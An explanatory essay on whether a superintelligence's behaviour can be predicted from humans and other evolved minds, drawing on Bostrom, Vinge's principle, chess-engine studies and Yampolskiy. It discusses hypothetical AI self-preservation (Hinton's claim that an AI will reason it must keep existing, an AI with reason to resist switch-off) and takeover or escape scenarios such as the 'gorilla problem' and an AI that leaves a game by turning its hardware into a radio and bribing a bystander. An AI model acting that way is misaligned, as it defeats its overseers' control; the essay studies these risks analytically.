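# Can the behaviour of a highly intelligent agent be predicted from the behaviour of humans and other evolved minds?

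## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms humans in almost every kind of thinking. Since nobody has observed one, people who forecast its behaviour mostly reason from the intelligent beings they already know: other humans and, to a lesser extent, apes, crows and dogs. Natural selection produced all of these, and it is an open question how far conclusions about them apply to a mind with a different origin.

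The gloomier forecast is that a superintelligence will want to dominate humans, because clever humans dominate whatever they can. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich reconstruct the modern reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?*, though they doubt that it applies to AI. Humans are not especially strong or fast, but because of their intelligence, they and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of all mammalian biomass. A still cleverer being with a human-like appetite for power and resources would presumably treat humans as humans have treated other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of the "gorilla problem": the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are cleverer, and the fate of humans could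 come to depend on machines that are cleverer still. Human Progress, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, describes such worries as a temptation to project "our own Darwinian demons" onto AI.

The optimistic forecast is that a superintelligence will be kind because wise humans are kind. *Solace* (Thompson, 2025) makes this forecast with very little qualification. Thompson, an AI commentator who used to advise the families of child prodigies, starts from research on gifted children. For example, the psychologist Lewis Terman studied more than 1,500 of them in the 1920s and found that the group's average nine-year-old scored about as well as an ordinary fourteen-year-old on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Thompson then cites the score of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. GPT-4 scored 55.68, compared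 with 50 for a child with an IQ of 170.

This is weak support. The questionnaire measures how well someone reasons about a dilemma on paper, which is quite different from how they behave. Thompson also uses the comparison with humans selectively, relying on it to predict kindness but setting it aside when a highly intelligent human did harm. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had an IQ of 167. Thompson attributes his crimes to a trauma in infancy, and adds that language models should avoid this because they do not suffer as humans do.

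In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI when he wrote it, makes the more careful claim that intelligence and goodness tend to go together. He holds that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he cites the abolition of slavery. He also treats the Second World War as a huge test of the idea, and he thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted the cleverer people. He grants that a superintelligence could exist that cared only about paperclips.

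The two forecasts contradict each other, but both are based on humans: Terman's children, the Allied physicists and the people who now decide what happens to gorillas. Each forecaster picks out a trait that accompanies intelligence in humans and expects it to accompany intelligence in other kinds of mind.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has used the sample of evolved minds to support both hope and fear about AI. Fortune (2025) reports his advice that developers should build into AI something like a mother's care for her child, because a baby's hold over its mother is the only model he knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* retells a podcast interview in which he asked his host how many examples there were of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the host said zero. Hinton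 also argues, without relying on the sample, that a capable AI will work out that it cannot reach its goals if it stops existing.

### Agents, intelligence and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions that tend to bring about certain outcomes. People, dogs and chess programs are all agents. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a narrower term, "AI agent", as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

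Intelligence is harder to define. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions and found that they commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with its environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when the goal or the environment changes. They summarised these features in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats this definition as one candidate among several, but it suits this question because it does not mention humans.

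In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on particular senses, goals or hardware. They point out that feats of memory and arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of human intelligence but turned out to be trivial for a machine. An IQ score does not help either, because it only ranks a person against other people. Measuring success by number of offspring would be worse, since bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth. Their mathematical version measures success by rewards, much as an experimenter guides an animal with food, because nobody can assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions.

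The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" in nearly the same sense, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition leaves out good judgement about what is worth wanting, which Bostrom illustrates with an imaginary character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Many people would call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and so could be very intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

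An agent can have two kinds of goal. It pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it reach a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but most people do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of things they do care about. The two kinds of goal can look alike from the outside, since a person who saves money may value it for its own sake or may want to buy a house.

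Evolved intelligence, finally, is the intelligence of humans and other animals, which natural selection produced.

### Selection, programming and training

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Where all three hold, traits that helped ancestors leave descendants become common over the generations. Nobody chooses the outcome, and the process shapes motives as well as abilities, because animals that felt no hunger or fear left fewer young. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun conclude that AI systems, which did not go through this process, had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, however, argues that commercial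 competition puts AI systems under natural selection too. Boudry and Friederich answer that, as long as people do the selecting, the process looks more like the domestication of animals.

In deliberate programming, people write the rules themselves. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of moves and judged the resulting positions by fairly simple criteria. Its engineers understood the code in every detail, so *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the site If Anyone Builds It, can state flatly that Deep Blue had no passion for chess.

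Most current AI is made by training, which means adjusting a model's internal parameters step by step so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight setting the strength of each connection. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm shifts the weights to improve its performance, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The developers pick the examples and the measure, but unlike in programming, they do not write the rules that the network ends up following and often cannot say what those rules are. Training also differs from natural selection, because people choose what counts as success.

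Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on a vast quantity of text, at first to predict what comes next. Developers usually then refine the model. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones, and adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kind more likely. The rewards can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and computer code, from automatic checks. Developers can then turn the model into an AI agent by adding software that lets it plan ahead and act on the world.

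### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the assumption, without argument, that a non-human mind works like a human one. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of someone who expects future AIs to resent their unpaid work and take revenge. This person assumes that anything intelligent enough to notice it was working unpaid would also feel wronged, but a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry behind human vengefulness.

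Mechanomorphism is the opposite assumption, that an artificial mind must behave like a stereotypical machine. Kasparov made this assumption in 1989, when he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him because machines lacked intuition and imagination. Seven years later, an early version of Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost his next one against Deep Blue.

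On this definition, the missing argument is what makes a prediction anthropomorphic, whatever its conclusion. Somebody who tests a language model, finds that it flatters people, and predicts that it will keep doing so has not anthropomorphised it, even though flattery is a human habit. A prediction can also be anthropomorphic when it supports a view one already holds. The essay on If Anyone Builds It warns that AI may well wipe out humanity, but it rejects the story about vengeful AIs, even though that story would support its warning.

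### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about superintelligence and human nature tend to confuse three questions, often mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

Whether all minds must resemble evolved ones is a question about the space of possible minds, the set of all minds that could exist. One possible mind that did not resemble them would show that the answer is no, even if nobody ever built it. No survey of actual people, however large, can settle the question. Thompson overlooks this when he calls brilliant minds without a conscience "impossible monsters" based on how gifted humans and a few recent language models have turned out.

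Whether a particular artificial mind will probably resemble evolved ones depends on what data and rewards people used to make it, and for what purpose. Countless possible minds may have nothing human about them, while the ones companies build out of human writing may still have a good deal in common with humans. Aaronson separates the question of which minds are possible from the question of which are likely. He accepts that a mind could master all of moral philosophy and never use it to question its devotion to paperclips. But he denies that such a mind would come about easily, and thinks somebody would normally have to work to separate its intelligence from its goals.

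A mind may be utterly unlike a human one and still be predictable in important respects. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. No human is like that, but someone who knew the AI's goal could predict much of its behaviour, including that it would count the grains. Similarity doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they are often wrong even though their brains are nearly identical in design.

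Zador and LeCun's argument is an example of how easily the questions merge. They start from the premise that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct, and conclude that humans are unlikely to end up under the control of machines. If the premise is right, it removes one reason to expect trouble. But an AI might still seek to survive or gain power for some other reason, and nobody can predict what it will do until that question is settled.

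### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom is best known in this debate for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal. He argues that the thesis still allows some predictions about what a superintelligence would want, and he offers three grounds for making them.

One ground for predicting an agent's behaviour is its design. If the people who build an agent can give it a particular and lasting final goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Somebody could make this prediction before the agent existed, just from knowing who was going to build it and what they wanted. The prediction depends on the builders being competent, so Bostrom calls this ground "predictability through design competence."

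If engineers made a digital mind directly from a human template, it might inherit that person's motives and possibly keep them even after later enhancements had made it superintelligent. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, a still hypothetical technique for reproducing a particular brain in software in great detail. He advises caution even in this case, because the copying or the enhancement could corrupt the person's values. He wrote before today's kind of language models existed, and he does not discuss whether a mind that learned from human writing would inherit similar motives.

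The remaining basis for prediction is convergent instrumental reasons. Some instrumental goals serve so many different final goals that we may expect a capable agent to pursue them even if we know very little about what it ultimately wants. Bostrom adds that this method should become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which instrumental goals serve its final goals.

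Humans play a different role in each of these grounds for prediction. A forecast from inheritance treats humans as the original from which the agent was copied, so facts about human motives are direct evidence. A forecast from design treats humans as builders, so the relevant facts are what they intend and how good they are at achieving it. A forecast from convergent reasons doesn't depend on facts about humans, except perhaps as an illustration. The grounds can also support different predictions about the same agent, for instance if its designers meant it to accept being switched off but its goal gave it a reason to stay on. The later sections discuss what it would mean to predict an agent smarter than the person making the prediction, and then test each ground.

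## What can be predicted about a smarter agent: its actions or its results

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a page on a website about AI alignment. He concluded that authors should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He later thought of another option, making them senile, which a television comedy had used.

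An author has to think of everything clever that a character thinks of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, turned Vinge's remark into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allows that authors can cheat a little by planting the means of solving a problem in an earlier chapter, picking only problems they know how to solve, or decreeing that a plan which merely sounds brilliant succeeds. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. People who forecast a real agent's behaviour have none of these advantages, because they don't choose the problems it will face or decide whether its plans work.

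### Vinge's principle

According to Vinge's principle, the version of the rule for real agents, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example, and the argument is easiest to follow with an imaginary club player, Anna.

If Deep Blue plays chess better than Anna, she cannot predict its move in every position. Otherwise, she could play those moves herself. The result of a chess game depends only on the moves, so she would do as well as Deep Blue against any opponent, which contradicts the assumption that Deep Blue is better.

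Each step of the argument depends on a condition that chess meets. Anna's predictions must cover every position she might reach in her own games, and she must make them before her clock runs out. She must also be able to carry out whatever she predicts. A tennis coach may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. The argument therefore applies to the choice of actions and has little bearing on agents whose advantage lies in strength, speed or equipment.

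### Exceptions to the principle

A person could in principle work out Deep Blue's exact moves by following its program with pencil and paper, as a reader of Arbital's page objected. But the program would still determine the moves, and the person would only be carrying out its calculations. Arbital's version of the principle excludes this case because it concerns prediction without the aid of a machine. The calculation would also take too long for the prediction to be useful.

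Engineers could run the same chess program on a second computer and see its move in a given position before the original made it. The two moves would match if the program used no random numbers and both machines searched equally far. People cannot predict one another this way. The copy must also receive the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange in chess but much harder for an agent that deals with the outside world.

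The principle also fails in domains simple enough for people to know the best move. Anyone who has learned the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Even then, an observer may not know which of several equally good moves it will choose. The best move is sometimes clear in chess too, for instance when a player has just lost a piece and can obviously recapture.

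An observer can predict a distribution of moves without knowing how to play well. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can give each move in a position with 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent. Over many such positions, these forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5 per cent chance will occur 5 per cent of the time, but they won't help anyone play well. A stronger player can concentrate the probability on three or four moves but still has to choose among them, and that choice may be what separates a strong player from a champion.

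Explaining a move afterwards is easier than predicting it, just as checking the answer to a crossword clue is easier than finding it. Commentators often explain moves they would never have found. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which is about predicting the move beforehand.

The argument also doesn't rule out predictions that are nearly always right. Suppose Anna has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each of Deep Blue's moves, independently of the others. Her chance of predicting all 40 of its moves in a game is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent, and on average she will miss two. Real errors would probably cluster in difficult games, so she would predict every move in more than 13 per cent of games. But the two moves she misses could be the ones that win the game. If she played the moves she predicted, she might match Deep Blue on 38 moves and lose because of the other two.

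### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

As a chess program becomes more powerful, we can be less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict which way the car will go at any junction, but you can confidently predict that it will end up at the airport. You would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and took an entirely different route.

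Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process without predicting its steps. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later online discussion of the essay, replied that this is also possible with coins, which are not intelligent. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly include between 450 and 550 heads.

The commenter is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable outcome are not a sign of intelligence. But the total of many coin tosses can be forecast from the probabilities for the individual tosses, while an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue shows that Deep Blue's results can't be forecast from the probabilities for its individual moves.

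An observer watching Deep Blue could assign a probability to each legal move in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. If the observer gives a certain queen move a 30 per cent chance, RandomBlue has a 30 per cent chance of making it. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to beat a strong opponent and RandomBlue to lose. The difference is largest when the observer gives every legal move the same probability, because RandomBlue is then equally likely to make any move and a beginner could beat it.

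A perfect reasoner could not assign the same move probabilities to Deep Blue and RandomBlue and still give them different chances of winning. Probabilities for every move in every position determine the probability of every possible game, and therefore of each player winning. Human observers can expect different winners only because nobody can carry out that calculation. They are confident in Deep Blue because they know that its program searches for winning moves and is good at finding them.

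The observer should interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program plays it. Suppose the observer gave a move a probability of 1 per cent. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue's search must have rated it above every alternative, including the observer's favourite, so the observer should conclude that the move is probably better than it looks. If RandomBlue plays it in the same position, RandomBlue has picked by chance a move the observer thought was poor, so the observer should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner.

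### Putting a number on the result

Chess players have a standard way to forecast results without forecasting moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For an advantage of 400 points, this is 1 divided by 1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points, it is 1 divided by 1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score is not quite the same as a probability of winning, since a player could score 0.91 by winning 82 per cent of games and drawing the rest. As Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out, even 200 points correspond to a win rate of roughly 75 per cent, which is usually better than the best record of any team in American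 professional basketball.

Someone who had never seen a chessboard could use the formula to forecast the result of a match between two players they had never met, because it doesn't refer to any moves. The larger the gap between the players, the more confident they could be in the forecast.

The formula depends on past results against comparable opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered a chess-playing neural network on the website Lichess, where it earned a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. They suggest several reasons, including that other programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. A superintelligence would have no past results, so a forecaster would have to judge its ability in some other way.

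### How often humans and engines choose the same move

The 95 per cent figure was only an illustration. Several research groups have measured how often human players and strong programs choose the same move, and the measured rates are far lower.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took 10,000 games between humans on Lichess from each of nine bands of player ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each player), which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per band. In each position, they compared the human's move with the choice of two kinds of chess program. Stockfish, then the world computer champion, searches ahead through continuations, and they tested it at 15 search depths. Leela Chess Zero is a neural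 network that learned by playing against itself, and they tested versions from various stages of its training.

Stockfish chose the human's move between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on its search depth and the players. The best version of Leela reached 46 per cent. Tang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, in which the deepest-searching Stockfish they tested matched the weakest group of players 37 per cent of the time and the strongest group 45 per cent. Better players choose the engine's move more often, but even the strongest group chose a different move more than half the time.

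These figures also mean that a player who tried to predict Stockfish by asking "what would I do here?" would have been wrong in most positions. They probably slightly understate how well humans can predict the engine, because the players were trying to win quick games. Someone who had an hour per move and was trying to think like an engine might have done better.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that one side chose a worse move, because many positions have several good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their models matched humans more often when one move was much better than the rest. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the study chose the same move only 47 per cent of the time. Both are very strong players with the same goal, yet someone who used one program's moves to predict the other's would have been wrong more than half the time. It would have been much easier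 to predict that either program would beat an average club player.

Programs trained to imitate people do better at predicting them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network called Maia on millions of human chess games, with a separate version for each rating band, and it matched human moves up to 53 per cent of the time. Maia did not search ahead. Search makes a program a better player, but when the researchers added it to Maia, its predictions of human moves became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) reported that a successor to Maia had set a record of 57.1 per cent on a test set of 884,049 positions, up from the previous best of 55.9 per cent on the same positions.

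The best specialist predictor of human chess moves still gets more than four in ten wrong. If its successes were independent, it would predict 40 human moves in a row about twice in ten billion attempts. Humans play much weaker chess than the best programs, so an agent's exact actions can be hard to predict even when the agent is no smarter than its observer. Vinge's principle gives one reason why actions can be hard to predict, and the variety of human habits and of acceptable moves gives others.

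Ruoss and colleagues came close to testing the central step of Vinge's argument, that anyone who can predict a player's moves can play as well as that player. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million games. They then trained networks to predict those estimates and had each network play the move with the highest predicted value. One of the smaller networks picked Stockfish's top move about 63 per cent of the time. Larger networks predicted the estimates more accurately and played better. The largest reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament among programs, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would be expected to score about 0.91 points per game against that network. This fits the argument well, because good but incomplete prediction of a stronger player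 produced a good player that was still clearly weaker.

The networks also had a weakness that resembles RandomBlue's. When a network was winning easily, it could rate several moves as certain wins. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it might switch back and forth between winning plans, and it sometimes drew the game even though it had rated each of its moves as excellent. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. The researchers fixed this by using Stockfish to choose among the moves when the game was nearly won.

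### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

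The proof has the same exceptions as the chess argument. Someone who ran a copy of the superintelligence could learn its decisions without becoming any smarter, so the proof can only apply to predictions a person makes by their own thinking. The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that there is at least one decision the person cannot predict. They might still foresee 95 per cent of the superintelligence's decisions, or hardly any.

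The proof does not apply to predicting results, because someone can know that Deep Blue will win without being able to play like it. Yampolskiy accepts this and claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently". He grants that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He writes that Deep Blue's developers did not know what it would do on each turn but could predict that it would try to win.

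Yampolskiy also places his proof alongside Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and it does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. Yampolskiy himself reports work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes that nobody can forecast in full detail without simulating every step. They found that some of these are predictable at a coarser level of description.

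Yampolskiy's most serious conclusion is that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This would follow if safety required knowing every action in advance, but some guarantees hold whatever the agent chooses. In the chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, for example, a separate program listed the legal moves, and the networks could choose only from that list. The researchers could be certain that a network would never make an illegal move, even when they couldn't predict which legal move it would choose. But this guarantee was possible only because the rules of chess specify everything a player can do.

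### Options nobody has thought of

Outside games, there is no such list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which is about agents whose possible strategies humans cannot fully foresee, returns to tic-tac-toe, where a human who knows the game can hold any opponent to a draw. In its example, the computer can use its own transistors as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that the human was safe from defeat only while the computer had to stay within the game.

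In the stronger form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that the observer does not know. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over its surfaces. But if someone showed them a complete drawing of an air conditioner, without explaining or demonstrating the machine, they could not tell that it would work. A chess commentator, by contrast, can recognise a good move after seeing it.

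An agent can surprise humans in this way without being more capable than them overall. It may search among options that humans tend to overlook, and Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are cases of this.

Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides about how far strong uncontainability extends. One argument for expecting a lot of it is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is an example, and newly discovered ways to exploit it have often surprised people. A second argument is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, although they belonged to the same species as the people who used them. This comparison illustrates how much unknown facts matter, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the twentieth century's advantage came from accumulated knowledge and not from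 better brains.

People can, however, rule out some outcomes in domains they understand very well. Chemists, for example, are confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, similarly proposes using the laws of physics to rule out some futures even after machines become dominant. Such forecasts are useful because they require no knowledge of the agent's plans or goals, but they leave open an enormous range of behaviour.

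Uncontainability also limits what we can learn from a forecast of results. The passenger going to the airport can predict the arrival, but perhaps not whether the driver will run a red light or scrape a parked car on the way. In chess this hardly matters, since only the result counts. When an agent acts in the world, people may care far more about the side effects than about whether it reaches its goal. We can't infer anything about the side effects from a forecast that the agent will succeed, unless avoiding them is part of what it wants.

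### Knowing the goal

Yudkowsky writes in an essay on Read the Sequences that he plays chess too badly to tell Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster. If he had to guess either man's next move in a given position, he would name the move that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

He can make that prediction because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes Kasparov is good enough to do it against this opponent. In the airport example, the passenger must likewise know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, and must trust the friend to plan a route and to know the city well enough to follow it. The passenger does not need a map, or even to know where the journey starts.

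Predicting an agent's results requires knowing its goal as well as its ability. A chess master who wants to encourage a young child may play to lose, and will do so very reliably. Someone who knew the master's rating but not this intention would use the Elo formula and confidently predict the wrong winner. The error would be larger with a stronger player, because the formula would give a higher expected score to someone who was trying to lose.

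In a serious chess game, an observer knows from the rules what each player wants. Agents in general have no such rules, so a forecaster has to learn the goal another way, such as by examining how the agent was designed. If a friend taking you to the airport secretly wants you to miss your flight, their knowledge of the city will make it easier for them to get you there too late.

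## The argument that evolved minds are not a template for all minds

The usual argument against assuming that an agent whose goals are unknown wants what humans and other animals want is that evolved minds are only a few of the minds that could exist, and that they have many of their features for reasons that do not apply to the rest. If this is right, the fact that humans and other animals want food, safety and company is a poor reason to expect a clever new agent to want something similar.

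### The space of possible minds

As Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*, the British philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to compare all sorts of behaving systems by surveying what each can do and working out what mechanisms would explain it. He proposed this in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" as an alternative to dividing the world into things with minds and things without. He suggested that systems might differ, for example, in whether they can model other minds, postpone pursuing a goal, or have motives about their own motives. He also expected sharp breaks between kinds of mind rather than a smooth scale.

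On this view, animals differ from humans in more than their level of ability. An article on the reading site Pocket describes humans as a cluster in one part of the space of minds and calls them "a monoculture" compared with birds, whose minds specialise in very different things.

Yudkowsky turned the idea into a warning about AI in 2008. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. The area around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than humans but are still recognisably people, and the area around that contains the minds such people might grow into. The rest of the map, by far the largest part, contains everything else, including very strange AIs. Yudkowsky thinks asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question because the word covers so many different things. He compares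 the word to one for everything that isn't a duck.

He therefore advises against claiming that something is true of all minds or of none. If we consider only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, he writes, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That number, which is about 300 billion digits long, overstates how many minds there are, since most strings of bits don't describe one. Some universal claims also hold however many minds there are, such as the claim that no mind can store more information than its memory has room for.

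Bostrom made the same point in 2012 using the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. He argued that their personalities seem far apart only because we are used to comparing humans with humans. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose, and would see the same layers and types of neuron under a microscope.

Yampolskiy tried to define the space of possible minds mathematically. If every mind could be reproduced by a computer program, then each mind corresponds to a string of ones and zeros, and so to a whole number. He proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one with a favourite number, then repeatedly copying it and raising the copy's favourite number by one. The proof works, but it shows little about how much minds vary, because a different favourite number hardly matters for predicting behaviour. An infinite collection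 can be quite uniform. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, and all of them are divisible by two.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has done much to keep Sloman's phrase in use. In his essay *Conscious exotica*, which RealClearBooks carried in 2020, the space of possible minds includes creatures that could have evolved on Earth under different conditions and life elsewhere in the universe. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) is mainly about consciousness. Shanahan suggests that several aspects of consciousness occur together in humans but might occur separately in an AI, which could be aware of its surroundings without having emotions or being able to suffer. This matters for prediction because people often infer one trait from another. Someone who sees that a robot notices everything around it may assume that it also fears being switched off, since awareness and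 fear go together in animals.

According to the *Minds talk synopsis* (2026) from AISB, a British society for AI research, people who take too narrow a view of minds risk anthropomorphising AI and also treating human thought as a mere machine-like procedure.

### Why humans differ so little from one another

Yudkowsky puts all humans in one dot because they belong to a sexually reproducing species. A complicated organ, such as the eye, depends on many genes working together, and each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose an organ needed 20 genes, and half the population carried each one, independently of the others. Only about one person in a million (0.5^20) would have the full set, and most of that person's children would not, so selection could do little to favour the organ.

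A complicated organ therefore has to develop gradually. One useful gene spreads until nearly the whole population has it, and then another gene that depends on it can spread. Once many genes depend on an earlier one, the earlier gene hardly changes, because a mutation in it tends to break everything that relies on it. Yudkowsky's example is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has barely changed in two billion years.

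This explains why humans share the same basic design. Traits such as height or how easily a person is frightened can still vary a lot, because that variation does not require a new set of cooperating parts, and experience adds further differences. Bostrom also concedes that a seemingly small difference in the brain can have large effects on how it works. But even two people who disagree about everything have almost certainly both felt hunger, fear and embarrassment.

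Engineers don't face this restriction, because two computer programs never have to produce working offspring together and so need not share any parts. Yudkowsky concludes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia. The comparison is a little misleading, because the molecular components that a human and a petunia share don't give them similar minds. Engineers also copy useful designs from one another, so their freedom to build very different minds doesn't determine how different the minds they build will be.

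### The argument and how far it goes

The argument that evolved minds are not a template has three premises and a conclusion:

- Evolved minds are a small part of the possible ones.
- Many of their features exist because natural selection favoured them in particular environments.
- A feature with that cause need not appear where the cause is absent.
- So nobody can assume that such a feature will appear in every mind.

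Our ancestors who felt disgust at rotten meat were less likely to poison themselves, so they left more descendants. A computer program has no stomach and no such ancestors, so we have no reason to assume that it would feel disgust. Somebody might still build a program that did, perhaps to inspect food.

The argument applies only to traits that minds have because of their particular history. Some traits of evolved minds may be needed by any capable mind. For example, an agent with no memory could not carry out a plan that depended on what it had just done, whether it evolved or was built. So before applying the argument to a trait, we need some idea of why evolved minds have it.

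The conclusion is also only that human-like traits are not necessary, a much weaker claim than that they are improbable. One possible mind without disgust would show that disgust isn't necessary, even if evolved minds made up 99 per cent of all possible minds. The argument therefore hardly depends on the claim that evolved minds are a small part of all possible minds.

People who want the stronger conclusion often rely on that claim. Yampolskiy, for instance, expects the study of possible minds to reveal the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge. But even if most possible minds are inhuman, the minds people build may not be. Very few of the roughly 2 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters are English, but 20 letters copied from an English newspaper nearly always are, because someone chose them to form English words.

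A trait also does not become improbable just because natural selection is absent. Without selection, the probability that a mind has the trait is the probability that something else produced it, and we cannot tell from the premises what else might do so. A program that manages a power station almost certainly has no taste for sugar, because it is hard to think of anything that would give it one. But a program that learned to write from millions of human letters will probably apologise a lot, even though it did not evolve to keep the peace in a tribe.

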